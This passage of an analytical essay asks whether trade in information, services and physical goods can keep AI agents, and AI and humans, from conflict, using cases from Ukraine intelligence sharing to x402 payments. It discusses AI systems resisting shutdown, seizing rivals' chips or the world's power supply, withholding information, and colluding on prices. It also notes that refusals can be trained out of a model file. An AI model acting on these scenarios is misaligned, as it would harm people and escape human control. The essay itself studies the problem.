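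Ukraine kept everything the Americans had already sent. Defense One (2025) cites a journalist's report that Ukraine lost alerts, targeting data for HIMARS rocket launchers and real-time information for long-range strikes. According to the Daily Herald, a Ukrainian officer in Russia's Kursk region told reporters that the last American coordinate he received for a long-range drone strike came on 3 March, two days before the announcement.

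In the Kyiv Independent's *What Trump's intelligence sharing pause cost Ukraine*, the head of a Ukrainian AI company explained that to destroy a Russian oil depot, planners need to know not only where it is but also what was there last week and exactly where the key equipment stands. A buyer needs the depot's location only once because it stays valid for years, but needs regular updates on its contents because they change all the time.

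The loss was serious but not total, because Ukraine still had its own drones and radio interceptions, a few satellites and some help from France. None of the people interviewed considered the pause an irreversible catastrophe. Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025) adds that the CIA had earlier helped Ukraine set up at least three secret bases for intercepting Russian communications. This help reduced the harm the US could later do by withholding its own intelligence. Kasapoğlu reported in *Ukraine Military Situation Report* on 12 March that Ukraine had lost significant territory in Kursk, though the timing alone doesn't show that the pause caused this.

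The United States also risked losing intelligence. Just Security pointed out that Ukraine, which is uniquely placed to collect some intelligence on Russia, might share less of it, and that other allies might hold back too. But the United States could manage a week without Ukrainian reports far more easily than Ukraine could manage a week without missile warnings. Both countries relied on each other, and Ukraine's greater reliance gave the United States bargaining power, as Keohane and Nye would expect.

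After the pause, Ukraine had good reason to look for other suppliers. In January 2026 President Macron claimed that France now provided two thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, but this is disputed. Euromaidan Press' *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, contrasts the claim with a December statement by Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's military intelligence chief, that Ukraine still depended critically on the United States for satellite images and early warning. It also quotes a western official who thought this reliance could be largely reduced within months. Internazionale's *Macron says France now providing two thirds of intelligence to Ukraine* (2026) reports no sign that the United States had drastically cut its supply.

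A single percentage also doesn't show which information matters most. According to the Kyiv Independent's *France replaces US as main intelligence provider to Kyiv, Macron says*, only the United States can give early warning of ballistic missile launches. Suppose a stream of expiring information is worth 1 a month and the interest rate is 1 per cent a month. The present value of the buyer's loss if the stream stops is about 6 if finding a full replacement takes six months, and 100 if the buyer never finds one. Satellite photographs may be close to the first case, but missile warnings look more like the second.

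Even a short pause can weaken reliance, because it leads the buyer to expect more pauses. In the earlier example, a break cost 392. If the buyer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each month that the seller will cut it off for good, whatever the buyer does, the cost falls to 196. This applies Copeland's point about expectations of future trade to a stream of information.

### Licences for fresh data

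Companies also sell streams of information. Much of what Ukraine lost in the pause was imagery from Maxar, an American satellite firm that can photograph important places every three to four hours. Ukraine could have bought satellite images itself, but they were expensive.

AI developers also pay for streams of new posts from online forums. In its February 2024 filing for a stock market listing, the discussion site Reddit disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. The same month, Google announced an agreement that gave it continuing access to Reddit posts through the site's data interface.

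When such a licence expires, the contract may require the developer to stop using the old posts, but a model trained on them still has what it learned. The developer clearly loses licensed access to next year's posts, which include questions about new products and recent events. Reddit's bargaining power at renewal therefore comes mostly from future posts. The more of the same material a developer can get from other sites or by copying public pages without permission, the weaker that power is.

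Reddit expected at least $66.4 million from these licences in 2024, equal to about 8 per cent of its 2023 revenue. Losing them would hurt the company but not threaten its survival. Both companies also depend on Reddit's users, who write the posts. If they stopped, perhaps because they had begun asking chatbots instead, the licence would lose its value to both companies.

### Streams in both directions

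A one-way stream of information can make the buyer reliant while the seller cares only about the money. The seller still depends on the buyer somewhat, because information is nonrival. A grain merchant that loses a customer can sell the same grain to somebody else. A seller of information could have served that other customer anyway, so selling to them doesn't replace the lost payments. But a seller with thousands of customers hardly notices one leaving, and a seller that can take money by force may not care about payments at all.

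Reliance is stronger if each side supplies a stream of information that the other can't produce. Suppose A and B send each other advances that are each worth 1 a month. If both would need four months to reproduce the other's advances, each loses about 392 from a break. If B learns to reproduce A's in three days, B's loss falls to about 10 while A's is unchanged. B could then threaten to stop sharing, as the United States did with Ukraine, and would be tempted by any conflict that gained it more than 10. Two agents that run the same model on the same data could each reproduce the other's advances quickly, so neither would lose much from a break. The Five Eyes countries have avoided this partly by gathering intelligence from different parts of the world.

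Faster research would not necessarily make agents more reliant on each other. If AI doubled the speed of discovery for everyone, *g* might rise to 2 and *L* fall to 2, and the loss from a break would be 396, almost the same as before. If AI made advances easier to copy but no easier to make, *L* would fall to 2 while *g* stayed at 1, and the loss would drop to 198.

A slowdown in discovery would do more damage. If the value of new advances halved every year, the loss from a break would be about 58 instead of 392. If both sides expected discovery to stop after twelve months, the loss would be about 44. The agents would still be exchanging useful advances every month, but each would already have lost most of its reason to avoid a conflict.

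## What the record between states shows

AI agents have no decades-long record of trading with each other, but many pairs of states do, and some of those pairs later fought. Researchers have compared them to find out whether trade lowers the risk of war. Almost all their data are for goods, so their findings apply more directly to trade in grain than to the sale of a formula. The Soviet Union's transfer of industrial know-how to China in the 1950s is a closer match to the sale of a formula, because one side taught the other and then left.

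### Whether trade lowers the risk of war

Countries that trade a lot are often friendly already, and wars interrupt trade, so it is hard to tell cause from effect. Ling Feng, Qiuyue Huang, Zhiyuan Li and Christopher Meissner used the spread of air freight to address this problem. Meissner and Philip Luck describe the work in *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, a commentary for CSIS, a Washington research institute.

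From the 1960s on, better aircraft cut the cost of trade most for countries whose sea route was much longer than the direct flight. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is 14,000 kilometres, while the flight is under 3,000. Germany and Norway had a short sea route, so aircraft made little difference to their trade. No government chose these differences, so the extra trade they caused probably doesn't reflect existing friendship. Feng and colleagues estimate that when better aircraft doubled trade between two countries, the probability of a militarised conflict between them fell by roughly 30 per cent. They found the same pattern after 1985, when the Soviet Union opened its airspace and shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

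But cheaper flights also carry more people, so part of the effect may come from people getting to know each other, as Montesquieu would have expected, rather than from the fear of losing trade.

A 30 per cent reduction still leaves many wars. *Pax Economica and Its Discontents* (2026), a sceptical review essay, describes some predictions that ignored this. In 1999 the journalist Thomas Friedman wrote that no two countries with McDonald's restaurants had fought each other since getting them, but NATO soon bombed Yugoslavia. In 2005 he proposed that two countries in the same global supply chain would never fight, which Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 contradicted. The essay casts equal doubt on the idea that the spread of ideas across borders brings peace, since politicians now use shared social media platforms to boast about military strikes.

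### Other trading partners as substitutes

World trade grew enormously after 1950 without any clear fall in the number of conflicts. In *Make Trade Not War?*, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) offer an explanation. In their model, two countries negotiate over a dispute, perhaps about a border. Each knows better than the other how it would fare in a war, and may exaggerate its prospects to win a bigger concession. Negotiations are more likely to fail when war would leave the two countries only a little worse off than peace. They have more to lose from war if they trade with each other, but less if they also trade with other countries, because each can go on buying similar goods elsewhere.

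Their model lets us work out how much a lost supplier matters. Suppose a buyer spends equal amounts on products from *n* countries, all at the same price. The benefit it gets is then proportional to

*n*^(1/(*σ* − 1)),

where *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one country's product replaces another's. Martin and colleagues note that estimates of *σ* centre around 8. The table gives the share of the benefit that the buyer loses when one supplier disappears and it spends the same money on the rest.

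| Suppliers before the break | Poor substitutes (*σ* = 2) | Typical traded goods (*σ* = 8) | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 5.6% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.5% | 0% |

A buyer who switches to a second country's steel or wine still loses something because the products differ, but a buyer who switches to a second copy of a formula loses nothing. Identical copies fall outside the model, in which products from different countries always differ somewhat. Martin and colleagues note that having many partners gives less insurance against a war when products are close substitutes, because variety is then worth less. With identical copies variety is worth nothing, and one other holder protects the buyer as well as a hundred would. The table leaves out changes in price, however. In the resale model, a buyer left with one holder would face a monopoly price, so a break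 is harmless only if there were at least three holders before it.

Martin and colleagues point out that if goods from different countries were complements, each more useful alongside the other, rather than substitutes, more trade with the rest of the world might lower the risk of war between two countries. The same could be true of information. If an agent bought programs from many sellers, and those programs ran only on one partner's service, the agent would have more to lose from a break with that partner as its collection grew.

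Martin and colleagues tested their predictions on pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. Their main comparison has 223,788 observations, each covering one pair in one year, and 1,223 include a military dispute. About one in nine disputes was a war with at least 1,000 military deaths. The rest ranged from troop movements to blockades and attacks. To reduce the chance that a coming conflict had already affected the trade figures, they used figures from four years earlier. They also adjusted for distance, alliances, democracy and past disputes, among other things.

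They then asked what the risk of a dispute would have been in 2000 if trade as a share of each country's economic output had stayed at its 1970 level. The table gives the average yearly risk for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart.

| Trade assumed for the year 2000 | Predicted risk of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Actual trade | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two countries as in 1970 | 4.81% |
| Trade with all other countries as in 1970 | 3.41% |
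| Both as in 1970 | 3.67% |

Growing trade between neighbouring countries lowered the risk of conflict between them, but their growing trade with other countries raised it by more. Together, the two changes raised the risk by about a fifth. For countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, the effects were extremely small. Martin and colleagues think this is because distant countries have less to quarrel about.

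The evidence for the harmful effect of outside trade is stronger than the evidence for the peaceful effect of trade between the two countries. The peaceful effect was only weakly significant in the main comparison, and it disappeared when Martin and colleagues compared each pair only with itself over time. They attribute this to poor trade data for countries that fight. As a share of output, trade between the typical pair of neighbours grew by 154 per cent from 1970 to 2000, which by their estimate cut the risk of conflict by only about 7 per cent. Feng and colleagues' newer estimate is much larger. They found that doubling trade itself, rather than its share of output, cut the risk by 30 per cent.

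### How much trade a conflict destroys

Conflict between states usually doesn't end trade for good, contrary to the assumption used to calculate the cost of a break. Martin and colleagues estimate that a military dispute cuts trade between the two countries by more than 35 per cent, and that trade returns to normal around the seventeenth year afterwards. Their trade with other countries hardly changes. *Butterfly effects in global trade* (2023), which uses 60 years of data, also finds that border disputes and military disputes each reduce trade between the countries involved.

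Suppose the grain trade, worth 10 a year to the buyer, fell by 35 per cent and then recovered steadily over 17 years. If the buyer's benefit fell in proportion, the loss would have a present value of about 16, not 90, so many more conflicts would be worth starting.

Zeng (2024), in *Microchips and sneakers*, argues that because disruption ends, a state may accept a few years without trade to win something permanent, such as territory. If conflict stopped the grain trade completely for three years, the buyer would lose about 24. A permanent gain of 3 a year is worth 27, so a buyer sure of winning would fight. Trade can also make winning more likely, because a state can turn its gains from trade into military power.

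Zeng finds that trade in strategic goods, those with military uses, can promote peace when neither side is much better than the other at converting its gains into power. The effect can fade as the weaker side gets better at this. Trade between the United States and China grew more than a hundredfold from 1980 to 2010, yet tension between them rose. Trade in information may make the problem worse, because a state that has bought the design of a better tank can keep building it during a war, whereas one that buys fuel for its tanks runs short if trade stops.

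### What states trade

If some goods are harder to do without than others, the total value of trade is a poor guide to its effect on peace. *Heterogeneous Trade Interests and Conflict* (Dorussen 2006) argues that the effect should vary between industries. One reason is asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside the relationship it was made for. A gas pipeline to one customer has high asset specificity, as would a set of training data that suited only one partner's model. Another reason is that some goods matter more to a state's security. *From toys to warships* (Goenner 2010) starts from an American proposal to sell Saudi Arabia $20 billion of advanced weapons over ten years, and argues that such trade suggests closer interdependence than trade in toys of the same value.

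Hegre (2004), in *Size Asymmetry, Trade, and Militarized Conflict*, concludes from a model that trade reduces the incentives for conflict most clearly when two states are of similar size. This fits the requirement that both sides should lose a lot from a break.

None of these studies measures trade in licences, services or know-how, which is hard to do with the usual sources. Kang and Reuveny (1998), in *Bilateral Trade and Political Conflict/Cooperation*, for example, used quarterly data to examine whether changes in trade come before or after changes in political relations for four pairs of states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and Egypt and Israel. They could separate trade into ten commodity groups. Commodity figures, however, include a microchip that crosses a border but not the licence to make it or the advice of the engineer who designed it. There is therefore no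 direct statistical test of whether trade in copyable information keeps states at peace.

### The Soviet transfer to China

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build copies of Soviet factories under a programme known as the 156 Projects. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) puts the programme's value at about 45 per cent of China's economic output in 1949. The programme was closer to a sale than a gift, because the Soviet Union made no grants, charged world market prices for the machinery and lent China part of the money.

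Each factory was supposed to receive modern Soviet machinery. Soviet experts would then spend about three years teaching Chinese engineers, supervisors and technicians how to run and maintain the plant, check quality and plan production.

Both arrived late, and meanwhile the two governments fell out over politics and ideology. In July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts, who took their materials with them, and stopped sending machinery. Of the 304 steel plants in the programme, 98 had received machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither and kept using old Chinese equipment.

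Accidents strongly affected what each plant received. Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to copy the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. The Soviet instructors set out late because their translators were slow to learn Chinese. They trained the workers at Baotou but had to go home before reaching Tangshan. Gardner Clark, an expert on the Soviet and Chinese steel industries, visited in the early 1960s. He saw systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. Tangshan had an impressive modern plant, but its workers copied Soviet designs without thinking and produced a lot of scrap.

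Giorcelli and Li followed all 304 plants for four decades. Before the transfers, the three groups had similar output, output growth, productivity and workforces, so the later differences probably came from what the plants received.

Plants that had the machinery but no training produced no more than plants with neither for the first two years. After seven years they were producing 12 per cent more, but the advantage then shrank and was no longer significant after 20 years.

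The gain from training, by contrast, grew over time. Plants with machinery and training produced 7.9 per cent more than plants with only machinery after two years, 19.1 per cent more after 20 years and 48.7 per cent more after 40. The teachers had left by 1960, so nearly all of this gain came after the break.

Part of the explanation is that the trained plants made better use of the same machines. Soviet quality control, for instance, had cut the time to check the chemistry of molten metal from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct mistakes during production. The trained plants also learned how to replace what they had been given. The Soviet machinery was obsolete by the late 1960s, and these plants were much more likely than the others to adopt newer methods, including a steelmaking process they developed themselves. The experts had encouraged them to set up research laboratories,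 and they later opened schools for their own technicians.

The machinery was like the tractor in the earlier example. If relations had stayed good, plants with machinery but no training would probably have gone back to the Soviet Union for replacements when the machinery became obsolete. Training removed that need. China's leaders wanted this because they hoped to have complete production lines of their own and not depend on Soviet industry.

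The know-how also spread beyond the plants that received it. Plants that supplied or bought from trained steelworks produced 20.3 per cent more than those linked to steelworks that received only machinery. Giorcelli and Li think this happened partly because the trained steelworks ran courses for engineers from related plants. The Soviet Union earned nothing from these courses, just as the seller of a formula earns nothing when buyers pass it on.

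China still had a lot to lose in 1960, because two thirds of the plants had not received any training, but its reliance on future lessons did not prevent the quarrel. The Soviet Union, as the teacher, had much less to lose, so the reliance was never mutual. China also repaid its debts to the Soviet Union faster than it had to. In March 1969 soldiers from the two countries fought over an island in a border river. We can't tell from one case whether continued deliveries would have prevented the fighting, since the dispute had political causes that no trade in machinery would have removed.

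The plant comparison has limits. No plant received training without machinery, so the results don't show what know-how would have achieved alone. For almost 20 years after the break, a Western embargo kept the plants from buying replacements abroad, which probably made the machinery's advantage fade sooner. China also had a command economy in which managers tried above all to produce more steel. Even so, Giorcelli and Li found a similar pattern across all the industries in the programme. In 1985 and from 1998 to 2013, firms that had received know-how were far more productive than those that had received only machinery.

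### Whether a conqueror can take knowledge

These cases mainly show what a state loses when trade stops, but its decision to fight also depends on what it could gain. Around the end of the 1990s, the American political scientists Richard Rosecrance and Stephen Brooks argued that the rewards of conquest were shrinking as economies came to depend on knowledge. Rosecrance described "virtual states" that concentrate on design and finance and leave much of their manufacturing to other countries, so an invader would find little worth seizing. Brooks added that an occupier would have to restrict the free movement of people and information that such an economy needs. Skilled workers might leave, foreign investors would stay away, and factories would be cut off from foreign suppliers.

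Peter Liberman, another American political scientist, argued in 1996 that modern economies can be worth conquering, and showed that Nazi Germany had extracted a great deal from the industrial countries it occupied in Western Europe. Brooks answers that production has since spread across so many countries that a conqueror would capture only pieces of it.

Manchuria, in north-eastern China, shows the difference between taking machines and taking skill. Japan had built heavy industry there in the 1930s. In the months after the Second World War, the Soviet army sent machinery from the Japanese plants to the Soviet Union. By 1946, according to figures that Giorcelli and Li cite, the region's steel capacity had fallen by 50 to 100 per cent. But some Japanese engineers stayed behind, and the Chinese government used them to restart production and train young staff. Once Soviet help arrived, the government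 barred these engineers from the new machines for fear that they would spy.

Brooks's argument depends on knowledge being in the heads of people who can flee or refuse to work. If the expert is a model file, the conqueror needs only the file and enough processors to run it. The conqueror would still have to get past any encryption, and the model might have been trained to refuse certain tasks, although anyone who has the file can retrain it. An attacker may therefore gain more from attacking an AI agent than from attacking a country of engineers.

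Martin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that growing trade might give states more reason to attack if the winner of a war could force the loser to accept worse terms of trade.

However, a state can get knowledge without starting a war. The physicist Klaus Fuchs worked on the American atomic bomb and passed details of its design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy. A state that can steal a design secretly has less reason to fight for it, but also less reason to buy it, so theft weakens the restraint that trade can place on war.

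The owner of a stolen formula can still use it, so a thief that wants to be the only user has to destroy the owner's copy as well. With the formula again worth 10 a year to a sole owner and 4 to each of two competitors, either competitor would gain 6 a year, or 54 in total, if the other lost it for good.

Information that is easy to copy has some protection here, because its owner can keep several copies. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others, it will destroy all of five copies only 59 per cent of the time and all of twenty only 12 per cent. Its expected gain falls from about 49 with one copy to 32 with five and 7 with twenty. The owner has to hide the copies in different places, because an attacker that finds a shared store may find every copy in it.

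An attacker might instead destroy something that the other side can't duplicate as easily. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from using it. An agent that couldn't erase a rival's formula could attack the computers the rival needs to use the formula or make the next discovery.

### Economic ties as a sign of resolve

In *Investing in the Peace* (2001), Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer doubted that the cost of losing trade prevents wars by itself, because an opponent that knows a state is reluctant to fight can demand more from it. They thought economic ties help prevent wars by showing which threats are serious.

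Suppose agents A and B both claim the same data centre. B would give it up if it knew that A was willing to fight, but A could be bluffing. A values the data centre at 40 if it is serious, but at only 5 if it is bluffing, which is not enough to fight for. If A loses nothing by making a threat, it threatens in either case, so B learns nothing from the threat. B may then refuse to back down when A is serious, and the two end up fighting.

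Now suppose that A loses 10 by making any threat, because the threat interrupts its business with B or frightens its investors. If A is bluffing, it would lose 10 to gain 5, so it stays quiet. If A is serious, it still comes out 30 ahead. When B sees A make a threat and accept the loss, it knows that A is serious and gives way, without either side having to fight.

This mechanism needs much less from trade than the opportunity-cost argument does. A loses 10 once, and it doesn't matter whether A could find another customer next year. Keohane and Nye would call this "sensitivity." A short, damaging interruption is enough to distinguish a bluff from a real threat, even though the loss alone can't keep patient agents at peace.

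Gartzke, Li and Boehmer found that states with closer financial ties had fewer military disputes, apart from any effect of trade. In the doctoral dissertation *A Little Bit Louder Now*, Hauser (2006) statistically compared the signalling explanation with the older one, based on economic interests, and argued that signalling accounts for aspects of conflicts between states that economic interests do not. Researchers can count trade and wars more easily than they can observe whether a government has learned something from its opponent's losses, so this evidence is indirect. The estimates of Feng and colleagues also don't settle which explanation is right, because both predict that more trade means less conflict.

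Neither side can signal resolve this way after a completed sale of information, because they have no business left to interrupt. Ongoing trade in a hosted service or a stream of fresh data would work, if the loss is large enough to matter to the agent making the threat. A seller that cuts off one customer out of a thousand shows very little about its resolve.

Economic ties with third parties can also signal resolve. Investors who leave a country because it threatens its neighbour impose a cost on it whether or not the two countries trade. An agent could get the same effect without any trade, for example by publicly giving up a sum of money, as long as the other side can verify the loss. But signalling can only prevent conflicts that come from uncertainty about resolve. If A could take B's model file at little risk, A would still be tempted to take it even if both agents knew each other's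 intentions better.

### From states to AI agents

States differ from AI agents in ways that could make these results misleading in either direction. States mostly quarrel with their neighbours, over borders, resources and minorities, which is why the effects Martin and colleagues measured are concentrated among countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart. AI agents have no borders, but they might compete for computers, electricity or permission to act. Nobody knows how often they would, or which agents would be the equivalent of neighbours.

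Trade between states also moves more slowly than trade between AI agents could. Soviet experts needed about three years to train a steelworks' staff, and trade between states takes well over a decade to recover from a dispute. An agent that can copy a file or switch suppliers in seconds would lose less from a break than a state does. But most defeated states survive and resume trading, while an agent that deleted its partner would permanently lose that partner's future ideas.

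Martin and colleagues also assume that leaders care about the welfare of their whole country. They mention, but set aside, the possibility that leaders start wars because they enjoy the benefits while citizens and soldiers suffer the harm. That possibility can't be set aside for AI agents, because an agent that buys and sells for a company doesn't own the gains from trade. Whether it tries to avoid losing them depends on its training and instructions. The language models that withheld information from their own group, even though sharing it would not have hurt them, suggest that an agent's behaviour may not follow from what it stands to gain or lose. If the company bears the loss, its managers might still restrain the agent, but only if they notice in time what it is about to do.

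## What AI agents would still need to buy from one another

States mostly trade goods that a buyer uses up or wears out. AI agents might do so too, since an agent needs chips and electricity as well as knowledge. How long two agents rely on each other would then depend on what each still had to buy from the other after they had shared all their knowledge.

### Trading work or trading methods

Suppose agent A needs one hour to make a design and two to prove that a design is sound, while agent B needs two hours for a design and one for a proof. Each has 12 hours of computer time a day and wants equal numbers of designs and proofs. Working alone, each spends three hours on a design and a proof, so it makes four pairs a day. If A makes 12 designs, B makes 12 proofs and they swap half, each gets six pairs. Economists say that A has a comparative advantage in designs, because A gives up fewer proofs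 than B to make one. If they stopped trading, each would lose two pairs a day for as long as the trade would have lasted.

Now suppose that the agents instead swap the files that contain their methods, just once. Each can then make a design in one hour and a proof in one hour, so it makes six pairs a day alone. Both agents now have everything that daily trade would have given them, so neither has any reason to trade again.

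If A's speed came from something other than its method, such as a special chip, the agents would keep trading at least until B bought a similar one. Specialising could also save set-up time. If preparing for each kind of work takes two hours, an agent that knows both methods and works alone has eight hours left and makes four pairs. If A prepares only for designs and B only for proofs, each has ten hours left, and after swapping they have five pairs each. But any other agent with the same methods could take B's place, so A would lose very little if it stopped trading with B.

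Replacing a partner may also become easier. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms do work themselves when searching, bargaining and checking make buying it too expensive. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to do these tasks at very low cost, which would change what firms make and buy. Lower costs could increase both trade and switching between partners. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns of "hyper-switching", in which agents search for better options so constantly that markets lose cooperation they would otherwise have had. Nobody knows yet how common this would be.

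Some trade might instead move inside firms. Hadfield and Koh point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that human firms stop growing partly because people communicate slowly and need supervision. A firm of AI agents may not have these limits, and it could copy an improvement to all its agents at once. A firm that owned both A and B would give each of them both methods and need no outside partner for either kind of work.

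### Goods that nobody can copy

An agent that copies a model's file still needs processors to run it. Moonshot didn't have enough of them when demand for Kimi K3 overwhelmed its computers. The table lists things an agent would still have to get from somebody, however much it knew.

| What the agent buys | When it needs more | Whether an attacker could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Almost at once | Yes, by capturing a working power station |
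| Raw materials | When the stock runs out | Yes |
| Chips | When they fail or newer ones are much better | Yes, though fighting may destroy them |
| Land | Never if it buys, every year if it rents | Yes |
| Repairs and other physical work | At the next breakdown | Only by controlling the workers or robots |
| Early access, such as a fast link to a stock exchange | The next moment | Yes, by capturing the link |
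| A guarantee from a trusted agent | At the next deal with a stranger | Hardly, because strangers would stop trusting it |

Suppose A owns a power station and B owns chips, and together they earn 20 a year that neither could earn alone. With an equal split and a discount factor of 0.9, each would lose future earnings worth 90 if the partnership ended. They therefore rely on each other as much as the partners in the grain trade do, and learning each other's methods would not weaken that reliance.

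However, A could try to seize B's chips. Two agents can't use the same chip at once, as they can a formula, so trade in physical goods brings back a reason to fight. A guarantee or skilled repair work is harder to seize and may give the agents a better reason to keep the peace.

A good reputation may matter less to AI agents than to people, because programs can sometimes read each other's code. Hadfield and Koh describe program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. In the simplest version, two players each submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. Neither player can gain by submitting something else, so they cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Two agents could then trade fairly without needing each other afterwards. Each would still have to verify that the code it had read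 was the code the other was running.

### What AI agents buy now

Some of the best evidence on what AI agents buy comes from x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. When an agent requests something from a website that uses x402, the site returns a price along with 402, the web's standard code for "payment required". The agent's software pays in a digital currency and receives what it requested, without an account or a person's approval. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began testing a similar system that lets sites charge AI crawlers for each request.

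Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that agents had made more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. The sums are small, and TRM Labs, a similar company, puts the total value of all x402 payments at $52.68 million. *USDC im Aufwind?* (BTC-ECHO) reports that over 87 per cent of the payments Chainalysis studied were for ten cents or less.

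Many payments were not real purchases. Two common kinds of artificial trade, according to Forkast, are self-dealing, in which one wallet is both buyer and seller, and wash trading, in which the seller's money returns to the buyer. Using a method from the data company Artemis, the research firm Four Pillars reports that artificial payments averaged 64 per cent of the total between November 2025 and February 2026. The share has since fallen to between 20 and 30 per cent. Artemis keeps the details of its method secret so that traders can't evade it, which also means outsiders can't check it.

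A widely quoted figure, which OpenZeppelin (2026) repeats, is 75 million payments worth $24 million in 30 days. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* found only $3 million of that on blockchains, and $1.6 million after Artemis removed wash trades. a16z crypto invests in cryptocurrency companies, so it has no obvious interest in publishing a low figure. Other counts are close to it. iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins* gives $367,950 for the year's busiest week, and Forkast cites estimates of $28,000 to $40,000 a day for real trade. The table converts both to 30 days.

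| Source | Value in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Figure repeated by OpenZeppelin | $24 million |
| a16z crypto, payments found on blockchains | $3 million |
| a16z crypto, without wash trades | $1.6 million |
| iProUP, at the rate of the busiest week | about $1.6 million |
| Forkast, real trade only | $0.8 million to $1.2 million |

Even the higher filtered estimate is tiny for an activity involving so many large companies. These figures leave out what agents buy through ordinary subscriptions and bank cards, which is probably much more.

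According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), agents spend most on inference (answers from a hosted model), followed by data and search services. wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* also lists computing power and programming tools. Agents therefore already trade mostly in information, but they usually pay to use a model or get fresh data, and seldom buy a file that would remove the need to buy again.

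Agents also keep buying. BTC-ECHO reports that almost 90 per cent of active wallets now add money again within 30 days, up from 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. This shows a lasting need for the services, but not for any one seller. TRM Labs found that much of the trade in AI services in mid-2026 passed through a router, a program that forwards payments to different sellers. A buyer that uses a router may hardly notice when its supplier changes.

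Buyers who can get a model's file may pay others less to run it. American wallets made 88.1 per cent of the inference payments that Chainalysis could locate, and Chinese wallets made 0.1 per cent. In iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026), Chainalysis's head of research, Eric Jardine, suggests that Chinese developers run open models on their own computers and so pay outside suppliers less. China's restrictions on cryptocurrency could also contribute to the gap, but they can't explain all of it, since Chinese wallets made most of the payments for security checks and code analysis, according to wallstreetONLINE.

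People usually set an agent's spending limits. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* estimates that approving a payment by hand costs three to ten cents of a person's time, far more than a one-cent purchase is worth. Google's payment protocol, AP2, therefore uses signed instructions that state in advance what an agent may buy. For now, the people and companies who give these instructions, not the agents, would bear the losses from a break in trade.

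Hadfield and Koh also cite experiments in which pricing programs acting as sellers learned, without being told to, to keep prices above the competitive level. If AI agents selling the same formula did this, its price might not fall to almost nothing once buyers began reselling it. But buyers could still replace any one seller, and the others would gain its customers if it disappeared, so higher prices alone would not give sellers a reason to protect one another.

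### Contracts between humans and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that trade could keep the peace between humans and advanced AI systems if the law let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Current law treats AI systems as property, so an owner can switch off one whose goals differ from the owner's. This gives the system reason to resist and the owner reason to act first. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

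A contract not to fight would not help, because after a decisive attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein suggest ordinary contracts instead, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. A court can enforce each of these, and each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each side's gains total more than the 5,000 an attack would bring, so both prefer to keep trading.

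This calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just require more exchanges. But no number of exchanges is enough unless the parties discount very little from one exchange to the next. With a discount factor of *δ* per exchange, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth 3 / (1 − *δ*). This is only 30 when *δ* is 0.9, and it exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. Frequent trade can make *δ* that high. If the discount factor is 0.9 a year, the parties need at least 176 exchanges a year, or about one every two days, and must expect to keep trading at that rate indefinitely.

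The argument also depends on what the parties trade. The vaccine is a formula, which people could keep using after the two sides broke off relations. Computing time is a rival good, but the AI system could eventually own enough chips to meet its own needs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade in resources ends once each resource belongs to whoever can use it best. After that, peace depends on human labour.

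They think human labour could remain valuable even if AI systems were better at everything. Their example is Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She would lose $500 of income, so she pays Betty $300 to do them, although Betty takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI system whose main goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its computers so that it could use its chips for mathematics.

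This works only if people don't use up what the AI system is short of. An AI system short of AI chips would gain by hiring people, because people don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein say an AI system short of energy would have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Two AI agents have less reason to buy each other's labor, because both run on chips and electricity. Betty is useful to Alice because Betty's work doesn't take up Alice's time. If Betty were another AI agent running on chips that Alice could rent, Alice would need only the chips from Betty's owner. She could run a second copy of herself on them and finish in half the time. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to reproduce, partly because many cooperating copies could undo the incentives that trade provides.

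One historical case they cite supports this emphasis on services. The economist Saumitra Jha found less religious violence in Indian towns where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the Middle Ages. He attributed this to the fact that neither group could replicate the other's services, since Muslim merchants had advantages in shipping across the Indian Ocean. Such trade is much more like the power station and the chips than the sale of a formula.

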